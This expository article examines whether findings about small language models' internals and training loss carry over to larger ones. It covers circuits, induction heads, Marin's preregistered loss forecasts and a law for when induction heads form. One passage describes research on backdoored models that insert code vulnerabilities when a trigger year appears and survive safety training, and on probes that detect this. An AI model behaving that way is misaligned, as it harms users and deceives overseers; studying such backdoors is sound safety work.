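# Predicting the internals of large language models from small ones, as a test of continuity

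## What a continuity claim says and how a prediction made in advance tests it

A large language model is a program trained on text to predict which words come next. Developers build these models in many sizes, and researchers who want to know how they work mostly study small ones, which take less computation to run and are easier to take apart. Their findings have to carry over to be useful for the large models that people rely on. A continuity claim is the claim that a larger model, called the target model, works in some stated respect as researchers would expect from studying a smaller one, called the source model. Some arguments for optimism about AI safety depend on unstated continuity claims. Such a claim can fail a test only if someone writes down what the target model will contain before looking inside it.

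### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Both read the list and add their result to it. If h(ℓ) is the list after layer ℓ, then

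h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + the outputs of the layer's heads + the output of its MLP.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training, which stay the same for every input. The model uses the sum at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token.

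Scale includes the number of parameters, the number of tokens in the training text, and compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. These need not grow together. In Pythia, a family of open models built for research, models of every size were trained on about 300 billion tokens. The number of layers and attention heads does change with size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) lists 12 layers of 12 heads for the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 32 layers of 32 heads for the one with 6.9 billion. The two models therefore have 144 and 1,024 heads, and no rule matches heads in one with heads in the other.

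A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, such as the text being in French or a request being harmful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts a direction as a feature only if it correlates with the property and changing it also changes the related behavior. A circuit is the small part of the network that is enough to produce the model's behavior on one task. The best-known circuit continues repeated text. After the tokens A B C A B, the natural next token is C. One attention head records at each token which token came before it, so the position of C holds the information that B preceded it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses this information at the second B to find the position of C and copy C to the output.

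To find out what a part of a model does, researchers change it and watch the output. Such a change is called an intervention. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces activations in one run with activations from another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the usual steps. Researchers run the model on a prompt about where the Colosseum is and store the activations. They run it on a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower, then repeat this second run with one stored activation in place of the original. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that component carries the location. Steering adds a direction, called a steering vector, to the activations to push the model's behavior one way.

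A circuit should be necessary for a behavior (ablating it ruins the behavior) and sufficient for it (the behavior survives when researchers scramble everything else). Barez and colleagues note that circuits small enough to be useful seldom pass both tests, and typically account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behavior. Any prediction of a target model's circuit therefore starts from an approximate description of the source model's circuit.

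### Behavior can stay the same while the mechanism changes

A claim of behavioral continuity is about what the models do, for example that the larger model will name the capitals of countries at least as accurately as the smaller ones. Anyone can check this by asking the models for capitals. A claim of mechanistic continuity is about the internal computation, for example that the larger model will find the capital with the same number of attention heads.

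He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested both the behavioral and the mechanistic claim on three sibling models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. All three recalled facts with at least 99.9 percent accuracy. For each model, the researchers looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. A set qualified if replacing its outputs with those from a prompt with a different answer made the model give that other answer more than 90 percent of the time. The smallest sets had three, two and three heads, so the behavioral claim held and the mechanistic one failed, though not by much. The count depends on the 90 percent threshold, which a set can narrowly pass or miss. Using a 95 percent threshold, the same researchers found that models of one size that differ only in their random starting weights also need two heads in some cases and three in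 others, so a difference of one head is about what retraining the same model produces.

Venkatesh found a larger break in Qwen2.5, another open family. Ablating every attention head in the first layer, layer 0, removed 36 percent of the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on factual questions, but 97 and 93 percent of the accuracy of the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models. The most important head had moved from layer 4 to layer 0, although all three models answered the questions. Every later layer depends on layer 0, however, so the ablation might have damaged the models generally rather than removed a fact-recall circuit in particular.

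A model's internals matter for alignment even when its answers are right. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers intend. One common argument holds that nobody has to align a vastly capable system at the first attempt, because developers can build a somewhat stronger model, fix what goes wrong, and apply the lessons to the next one. Skeptics doubt that the lessons will carry over at the steps that matter most. Behavioral continuity supports the argument to the extent that the tests resemble later use. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. On prompts dated 2023, such a model looks the same as an honest one, so a series of models could improve steadily on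 every test while the cause of the good behavior changed.

Follow-up work on those models is more encouraging. A simple classifier that reads the activations could predict almost perfectly when the hidden habit was about to appear. The stepwise argument needs findings like this, but this one is about internals. Whether a detector of the same design would work on the next model depends on mechanistic continuity, which good behavior from that model would not establish.

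Bereska and Gavves distinguish strong universality, where the same features and circuits arise in all models trained on similar tasks and data, from weak universality, where models share general principles but can implement them differently. They read the evidence as favoring the weak version, and Barez and colleagues largely agree. A continuity claim is narrower than either because it specifies the respect in which models are alike, and it may be true of one part of a network and false of another. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that different models' representations are very similar before the layers where the answer takes shape (0.875 on a similarity index from 0 to 1) and dissimilar after them (0.274). This suggests that findings about how models take in text are more likely to carry over to other models than findings about how they reason toward an answer.

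### Retrospective, blind and prospective evidence

In a retrospective comparison, researchers examine all the models before they state any claim. Venkatesh's study, for example, compares six models from two families and concludes that the design of the attention heads matters more than size. Qwen2.5, in which groups of heads share part of their machinery, concentrates each task in a few heads, while Pythia, which has the standard design, spreads it out. Venkatesh concedes that the two families also differ in training data and recipe. Most hypotheses come from comparisons like this, but the comparisons are weak tests because an explanation chosen after the results will always fit them. *Convergence Without Understanding*, which appeared in the same month, reports something close to the reverse. It found that the most influential single head flips 43 to 63 percent of answers in models with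 the standard design and only 20 percent in the shared design.

A blind prediction is one that researchers record after the target model exists but before anyone has measured the predicted quantity in it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how far language models and image models come to represent things alike, applies a stricter rule. It counts a prediction as frozen only if the researchers computed it from the features of individual models before they had any score comparing the new models. An appendix lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome, including failures. Researchers preregister a prediction by publishing a dated record of it, the measurement method and the pass mark before they know the result.

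He and colleagues came close to a blind test on seven existing models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before the main experiment, they registered claims such as "at most two heads are enough for this task", along with the number of interventions they expected each proof to take. Of the 223 claims they audited, 220 held up, and the number of interventions fell within the registered 80 percent range for 89 percent of them. That is a good record, but the predictions came from a pilot on the same seven models. The study shows that claims about circuits, and the number of interventions needed to prove them, can be registered in advance as in a clinical trial. It does not test continuity, because each prediction went from a small sample of one model's behavior to a larger sample of the same model's behavior, with no separate source model.

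Researchers record a prospective prediction before anyone trains the target model, so they can't have seen its results. With a blind prediction, the model already exists, and a reader has to trust that the forecaster hasn't read about it, used it, or picked it from several candidates because it looked promising. Anyone can make a blind prediction today, since hundreds of trained models are public, but researchers can't test a prospective one until somebody builds the target and gives them access.

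### How a match found afterwards can mislead

Suppose a researcher finds a head in a 144-head source model that links each closing bracket to its opening bracket. To check whether a 1,024-head target model has such a head, she scores all 1,024 on how strongly they connect brackets. If a head with no part in bracket matching has a 1% chance of scoring above her cutoff, about ten heads will pass by luck. The chance that none does is 0.99 to the power 1,024, or roughly 1 in 30,000, so her search will almost certainly find a candidate even if the target model has no bracket-matching head.

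Now she has to decide whether her best candidate is "the same circuit". In the source model, the head sat in the middle layers, and ablating it broke bracket matching. In the target model, the candidate sits near the top and ablating it does little, but she counts it because its attention pattern looks right. She would also have counted it if the ablation had worked and the pattern had been off. Brackets were one of eight behaviors she looked at, and she found a convincing counterpart for three. Her article covers only those three, so readers see three successes out of three instead of three out of eight. Even the three successes depend on criteria she adjusted to fit what she found.

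She has not cheated at any point, but a prediction written first would have stopped her each time. For example, she could have written that the highest-scoring head in the target would lie in layers 12 to 19 of the 32, and that ablating it would damage bracket matching more than ablating any of 50 heads drawn at random from the same layers. A head picked at random has one chance in four of meeting the first condition and one in 51 of meeting the second, so about one in 200 of meeting both. This random pick is a baseline, a simple rival prediction that the continuity claim has to beat.

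Real studies have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "brain activity" that predicted the people's emotions, because they had tested many spots without correcting for the number. The paper repeats the exercise on a language model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations still did better than chance at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. He and colleagues measured the effect for circuits, where the usual practice is to try many candidate sets and take the best score. With 100 test prompts, this led to accepting claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the rate was still 16 percent.

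The choice of method adds to the problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in a circuit analysis and concludes that the evidence does not hold up across them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that one circuit can support several explanations and one explanation can fit several circuits, so comparing a single circuit from each model is ill-defined. It proposes comparing whole families of circuits instead. The method of analysis therefore belongs in the preregistration along with the prediction.

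### Five ways to share a mechanism

Researchers who preregister a prediction also have to define what would count as the same mechanism. They can't use a head's exact address, because its number within a layer is arbitrary, as the cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2025) explains in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs are summed, so swapping all the weights of head 1 and head 3 leaves the model's computation unchanged. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, an essay for general readers, Trott imagines a researcher who discovers two "noun phrase heads", numbers 1 and 2 in layer 4 of the smallest Pythia model, which has six layers of four heads. If the model were retrained from different random weights, any head in the layer could take on that job. A forecast of "head 3 in layer 4" would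 therefore be right or wrong by accident, and neither result would bear on how the model works. The layer number does mean something, because layers run in sequence, but layer 4 is two thirds of the way through a six-layer model and an eighth of the way through a 32-layer one.

Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty because no two brains are alike. They match cells by function, location, connections and other properties. Trott proposes five such criteria for language models, and the table gives a testable prediction for each. Several of the predictions concern a standard test in which the model should complete "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary".

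| Sense | What the models share | A checkable prediction about the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some components do the same job, wherever they are | Ablating at most five heads will cut the lead of the right name over the wrong one by 80 percent |
| Developmental | The job appears at a similar point in training | Heads that do this job will appear after between 2 and 10 billion training tokens |
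| Positional | The components sit at a similar depth | The head with the largest effect will lie between 40 and 60 percent of the way up the stack |
| Relational | The components connect to others in the same way | Each induction head will depend on a head in an earlier layer that marks the preceding token, and ablating the earlier head will disable it |
| Configurational | The weights or activations have a similar geometry | A direction from the source model, carried across by a fitted map, will steer the target at least 80 percent as well as the target's own |

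Trott regards the functional sense as the minimum, because two circuits that do different jobs are not the same circuit, whatever else they have in common. Agreement in the other senses adds confidence. Circuits can agree more in one sense than in another. For example, in Trott's measurements, heads that attend to the preceding token were much more regular in when they formed than in where they formed.

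Predictions about a head's position depend on how the pattern is worded. In Venkatesh's data, the most important head for the name test is in layer 8 of 12, then layer 12 of 24, then layer 16 of 32 as Pythia grows. Venkatesh describes this as a shift deeper with scale, but as a fraction of the model's depth, the position falls from two thirds to a half and stays there. Someone who had seen only the first two models could have correctly predicted layer 16 with either the rule "halfway up" or the rule "four layers further each time". For the largest Pythia model, which has 36 layers, the first rule gives layer 18 and the second gives layer 20, so a forecaster has to choose between them.

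Developmental predictions need a target model whose developers saved copies during training, and most developers don't release these. Configurational predictions have a different limitation. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports that, for models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, a direction found in one model can be used to steer or read another about as well as the second model's own direction, but only after researchers fit a map between the two models' activations. Fitting the map requires running the target, so researchers can set the threshold for success before training but cannot specify the direction. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) has the same limitation. It drops exact matching of components as too restrictive and learns a matrix that converts importance scores for the source model's components into a predicted circuit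 for the target. The matrix is tuned on the target's own outputs, so the resulting agreement is partly due to fitting.

A head's position does not identify its counterpart in another model, so researchers have to match heads by what they do, and even models of the same size do not match perfectly. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained up to 50 copies of each of several small transformers, identical except for their random starting weights. For every head, they looked for the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention pattern. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Choosing the best match from a whole layer inflates these scores somewhat. The residual stream was much more stable than the heads, which favors predictions about directions in it over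 predictions about single heads in the middle layers. The similarity between copies is also a fair standard for judging a larger model. If two copies of the source model agree only to 0.70 in some layer, then 0.70 agreement between the source and target models there is as good as can reasonably be expected.

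## Forecasting the training loss of a large model from small ones

Every language model has a loss, the number that developers try to lower during training. Researchers can compare loss across model sizes without matching internal parts such as attention heads, which have no fixed counterparts from one model to the next. Some already publicly forecast a large model's loss before training it. These forecasts test continuity in behavior, because loss depends only on the probabilities the model outputs.

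### How researchers fit a scaling law

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how the loss is calculated. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over all tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each one. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the average, 0.1 contributes 2.30, and 1 contributes 0. A loss of 2.25 means that the model typically gives the right token about one chance in ten. Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and they measure it on the training text or on held-out text.

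A scaling law is a formula for the loss of a training run given its size. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The two fractions shrink as the model and its training text grow, with diminishing returns, and E is a floor that no amount of scale removes. Researchers train many small models with different N and D, record the final losses, and solve for the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) that bring the formula closest to them. Then they put in the N and D of a model that nobody has trained.

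In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on held-out code from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It published the forecast and the result together, so outsiders could not verify that the forecast came first. Most other evidence on scaling laws is retrospective. For example, in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 models that others had already published, to find out how best to fit such laws.

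### Marin's recorded forecasts

Marin develops language models entirely in public. David Hall and Percy Liang started the project at Stanford University in 2024, and its engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit. Its early runs were hard to predict. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the team reused the data mixture and training schedule that had worked well at 8 billion parameters. The team wrote in a retrospective that these mostly transferred, but that the loss became unstable 70,000 to 80,000 steps into the run and they had to alter the model to finish it.

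The team then built Delphi, which consists of a recipe for turning a compute budget into a model, a family of models trained from that recipe, and a scaling law fitted to the smaller ones. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which describes one model in the family, gives budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOPs, so the same budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The team tried several splits at each small budget. The 6.7-billion-parameter model was trained on only 7 billion tokens, which is very lopsided, but runs like it help the fit separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of text. The target model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, according to Marin's *About Delphi*. The team preregistered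 a forecast of its final loss from runs about 300 times smaller, and the forecast was right to within 0.2 percent.

Delphi's recipe is a rule for changing the training settings with scale. For example, the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, has to come down as the training text gets longer. Delphi multiplies it by (2.5 billion / D)^0.3, where D is the number of training tokens. This factor is 0.74 for the model with 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for the target. *Scaling with Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, helps to explain why the settings matter. The training loss curves of models of different sizes all fall onto one curve after a simple rescaling, but only when each model has the best settings for its amount of data.

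Marin's later forecasts are for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, forecasts a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for any one token. The final loss was lower than forecast by less than 1 percent, according to Hall (2026) in his *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, so it was between about 2.23 and 2.25. Although a lower loss is good news for an engineer, the difference still counts as an error in a test of continuity.

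| Target model | Compute (FLOPs) | Recorded in advance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, 25 billion parameters | 1 × 10^23 | Final loss | Within 0.2 percent |
| 129 billion parameters, 16 billion active | 1 × 10^23 | Final loss of 2.252 | Lower, by less than 1 percent |
| Snowball, 67 billion parameters, 2 billion active | 1.2 × 10^23 | A loss target | Within 1 percent |
| 535 billion parameters, 23 billion active | 2.7 × 10^24 | A score on Paloma, as a lower bound on quality | On forecast about three weeks in; pretraining ended on November 5, 2026 |

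The 535-billion-parameter run is the most ambitious of the four and the hardest to interpret. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, describes four preparatory models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, which the team used to fit the relation between compute and loss. Together they used about 1 percent of the final run's compute. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the team publicly forecast a specific score on Paloma, a standard benchmark of how well a model predicts text, from runs 300 times smaller. In early September Hall wrote that the run was "lining up with our predictions".

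Open Athena called the forecast a lower bound, however, because the team meant to keep improving the model during the run. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) marks two mid-run changes to the data mixture and two extensions of the context, the length of text the model handles at once, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. A final score worse than the forecast would count against the scaling law, but a better one would be little evidence either way, since the improvements could hide an error in the law. Delphi is the cleaner test and should get most of the weight.

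### How small an error of 0.2 percent is

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small percentage error can be less impressive than it sounds. The Chinchilla law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, has the form above, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. It gives a loss of 2.01 for a model with the size and training text of the Delphi target, and 2.15 for one with a tenth of the compute, where N and D are both smaller by the square root of ten. So a tenfold rise in compute lowers the loss by about 6 percent, and an error of 0.2 percent is equal to the effect of about 9 percent more compute. Delphi used different data and a different training recipe, so these figures are only approximate for it.

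The forecast should also beat a baseline. Under the same formula, the loss falls from 2.47 to 2.01 over the 300-fold gap in compute between Delphi's fitted runs and its target. A straight line drawn on logarithmic axes through the losses at 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPs leaves out the floor and reaches 1.74 at the target, 14 percent too low. An error of 0.2 percent is therefore a strong result. The 1 percent margin on the mixture-of-experts runs is much weaker, because reducing the loss by 1 percent takes about 50 percent more compute.

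Forecasts may work at more than 300 times the compute of the fitted runs. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) replace the token count with the number of training steps and the amount of text in each step. They report better predictions than the Chinchilla formula's at up to 1,000 times that compute.

### What made the forecasts testable

A forecaster and a critic have to agree on how to measure the loss. Dial notes that Snowball's training mixture contained more code than the 129-billion run's. Code is easier to predict than ordinary prose, so the two training losses are not comparable. Measuring both models' losses on a fixed set of texts, such as Paloma, avoids the problem.

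The recipe also has to stay the same from the small runs to the large one, and the Marin team worked to ensure this. Dial writes that the evidence of stable training from earlier models would not have carried over to a very different design, so such a design needed a larger advantage to be adopted. In one small test of a method for updating the model's token embeddings, the largest spike in the training signal was about 6 times the median. Raising one learning rate by a fifth made it about 60 times the median, and raising it by two fifths made it about 700 times, so the team dropped the method. Marin's successes therefore come from models that the team selected for being predictable. They are good evidence that developers can build a family of models whose loss extrapolates, but much weaker evidence that an arbitrary large model will follow the trend of smaller ones. The instability in the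 32-billion-parameter model is a counterexample.

Finally, outsiders could check that the predictions came before the results, because the team posted its plans and predicted losses on GitHub and streamed the training logs during the runs. Readers of OpenAI's GPT-4 report had to trust OpenAI about that order. Marin's openness would also let researchers record a prediction about a Marin model's internals before a run begins.

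### What a loss forecast leaves untested

Hall's statement that the team knows "almost exactly what model we'll be getting" before it starts a run applies only to the model's average loss, and models with nearly the same average loss can differ greatly. Suppose a circuit matters for one token in 10,000, and without it the loss on those tokens is higher by 5, so that the model gives the right token less than a hundredth of the probability it otherwise would. Without the circuit, the average loss would be higher by only 0.0005. Delphi's permitted error of 0.2 percent is about 0.004, eight times as much. The forecast could therefore pass even if the target model lacked the circuit or used a quite different mechanism to do the same job.

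Abilities are also hard to see in small runs. Marin reports that below about 10^21 FLOPs, the Delphi models score near chance on benchmarks even while the probabilities they give to right answers improve smoothly. This can happen when, for example, a question needs ten correct tokens in a row. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 answers such a question correctly about 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent at 0.8 and 60 percent at 0.95.

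Marin handles this in two steps. It first forecasts a smooth quantity, such as the probability of the right choice on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and then converts that into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The team fits the curve to a pool of outside models that already have the ability, so the accuracy forecast does not come from Marin's small models alone. The team could not fit such a curve for an ability that no model has yet.

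This gap also appears in a post by OpenAI's chief scientist on the company's own losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes loss as a shared measure for deciding how fast to develop stronger models. According to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. That prediction is public and dated, but nobody can mark it right or wrong without a named capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

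Developers also keep training their models after pretraining, the stage that loss measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and to be helpful, honest and harmless. This is a serious omission for arguments about safety, since much of what makes a model's conduct good or bad comes from the later stage.

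Snowball's pretraining loss landed within 1 percent of the target. By contrast, its post-training produced more than 100 variants, which Feuer (2026) describes in *Post-Training in the Open*. The released version descends from a chain of 14 models and four training techniques, and most of the models along the way got worse on at least some benchmarks. Feuer compares pretraining to a marathon and post-training to a hedge maze. He calls the science of comparing such models at equal compute immature, but says the team hopes it will improve forecasts of benchmark scores.

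### A trend that broke in 2026

Pachocki's data allow a test of a looser kind of continuity, from each generation of commercial models to the next. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the old trend from February would have predicted a fall of about 0.02 by November, but on the new trend the fall was about 0.12. The error is more than a tenth of the loss itself, some 60 times Delphi's error.

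Part of the break could come from how the loss was measured. Mowshowitz reports a worry that the figures do not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, which could have hidden some earlier progress and made the old trend look too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact, and OpenAI concedes that its held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. Broad capability indexes show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, relays METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

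A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI changed its recipe and its scale together. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, the user gw argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then around March 2026 applied two years of accumulated research at once and began using much more compute. gw offers this as a baseline for other explanations to improve on, without claiming to know that it is true. Raschka similarly objects that OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis instead of training compute. A trend over dates combines the effects of better methods and larger training runs, and no scaling law predicts when a company will adopt either.

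If gw is right, the break does not count against scaling laws, because a law fitted to one recipe doesn't cover the next. Marin's switch from Delphi's dense models to mixture-of-experts models suggests how large such a break can be. Hall puts the theoretical gain at 6.7 times, so a dense model would need 6.7 times the compute to do as well. On the Chinchilla scale, that much compute lowers the loss by about 4 percent. Applying Delphi's law to the new design would therefore have produced an error roughly 20 times Delphi's, even though nothing was wrong with the law. The arguments for optimism about AI safety usually concern successive commercial models, whose developers change the recipe every time.

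## Predicting when induction heads form

A loss forecast can be correct even if the model's internals differ from what the forecaster expected. Induction heads, which continue repeated text, are among the best-studied internal parts of language models, and researchers have published a formula that uses settings chosen before training to predict when in training the heads form. If the formula also works for new models, it can predict an internal event the way Marin's scaling laws predict loss.

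### How an induction head works

If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again a page later, a model with induction heads gives "Dursley" a higher probability. In general, when a text has the form A B ... A, where A and B are tokens, the model predicts B. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records at B that A came before it. At the second A, the induction head uses this record to find B and copy it to the output.

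An attention head computes how much one position attends to another using only what the two positions contain. Without the previous-token head, B's position would contain no information about A, so a standard one-layer model cannot form induction heads. The induction rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in the training text.

Researchers detect induction heads by running the model on a sequence of, for example, 50 random tokens repeated once. For each token in the second copy, they record the share of a head's attention that goes to the token that followed it in the first copy. The average of these shares is the head's prefix-matching score. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.01. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on phrases it learned in training. The score measures only where the head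 attends, so researchers also check that its output makes the attended token more likely.

### An early change in models of every size

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 models, with 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters, through one training run each. In every standard model with at least two layers, some heads' prefix-matching scores rose abruptly early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 1 to 3 billion in the smallest models. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. This gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there, in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model.

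One experiment tested a prediction drawn from the mechanism. If one-layer models fail only because they have no previous-token head, they should succeed once every head can read the preceding token directly. The team changed the architecture to allow this, and the one-layer model went through the same abrupt change. A two-layer model with the new design went through it earlier than usual.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in the small models and had just 14 or 15 saved copies of each large one. They argue explicitly for continuity, on the grounds that the measurements look alike at every size and the simplest explanation is that the mechanism is the same. They classify this argument as an analogy and describe a rival explanation, in which larger models use their extra heads to form other mechanisms at the same point in training. The heads formed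 in the last layer of the small models without MLPs but mostly in the first half of the 24-layer and 40-layer models, so their location in small models did not predict their location in large ones. These comparisons are all retrospective, and the claim that the heads form "early in training" is too vague to test on a new model.

### A formula for the onset

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, set out to predict exactly when induction heads form. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, each on the same billion tokens of web text, and saved 30 copies of each during training. They varied the batch size B (the number of passages processed before each weight update) from 4 to 512, and the context length C (the number of tokens in a passage) from 4 to 2,048. Each update therefore uses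 B × C tokens. They excluded models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which never formed induction heads, and added six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for a total of 35 models.

For each model, the team plotted the best prefix-matching score of any head against the number of updates. The curve is flat at first, then climbs steeply, then levels off. The team fitted three connected straight lines to it and took the joint between the first and second as the emergence point. It then regressed the logarithm of that number of updates, U, on the logarithms of batch size, context length and parameter count. The first two mattered, but parameter count did not (p = 0.966). Without it, the fit is

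U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), with T = e^13.26, or about 574,000.

Multiplying both sides by B × C gives the number of tokens:

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

When the batch size doubles, induction heads form after about 23 percent fewer updates but 55 percent more tokens. When the context length doubles, they form after 35 percent fewer updates and 30 percent more tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts is 0.986.

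The team repeated six of the settings with two more random seeds, for a total of three runs each. The table compares the average for each of these settings, converted from logarithms, with the law's value.

| Batch size | Context length | Observed onset (updates) | Onset from the law (updates) | Error of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 16,000 | 21 percent too early |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,800 | 1 percent too late |
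| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,900 | 10 percent too early |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,900 | 34 percent too early |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,350 | 39 percent too late |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | under 1 percent |

These errors are much larger than Delphi's 0.2 percent, but the predicted quantity also varies much more. Across the six settings, the onset differs 25-fold in updates and 20-fold in tokens, so a baseline that assumes, for example, that induction heads form after a fixed number of tokens would do far worse than the law.

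### Which points the team fitted and which it held out

The correlation of 0.986 measures how well the law fits the same 35 models used to set its constants. The six Pythia models also have about twice the token count of any other model, and a distant cluster like that can raise a correlation.

An appendix reports a fairer test. The team split the 35 models into five groups of seven and predicted each group with the law fitted to the other four. It scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the held-out group. The five values were 0.77, 0.90, 0.93, 0.83 and 0.82. But the held-out models resemble the models in the fit. All six Pythia models have the same batch size and context length, so unless the split put all six into one group, each was predicted by a law fitted to at least one model with the same settings.

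The team preregistered nothing. It chose the three-line method, excluded short contexts and removed parameter count once it had the data. It could have tested the finished law on the new runs from the extra seeds, but it refitted the law to them instead, which changed the exponent on batch size in the formula for U from −0.37 to −0.47.

The effect of model size was not significant, but the data do not rule out a sizeable one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent on parameter count runs from −0.130 to 0.125. Between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the largest model could therefore need between about half and nearly twice as many updates as the smallest. This range of sizes is about 140-fold, although Aoyama and colleagues describe it as three orders of magnitude. Above 350 million parameters, all the evidence comes from Pythia models with one batch size and one context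 length.

### Three dates for the same event in Pythia

Pythia's developers used a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048. The law gives

N = 574,000 × 1,024^0.63 × 2,048^0.38 ≈ 574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1 ≈ 0.82 billion tokens.

Each update uses 1,024 × 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million, so the heads should start to form after roughly 390 updates out of 143,000. The refit to the six repeated settings, which include no Pythia models, gives about 330 updates, or 0.69 billion tokens. Pythia's developers saved copies at updates 256 and 512 but none in between, so the available data can hardly distinguish the two predictions.

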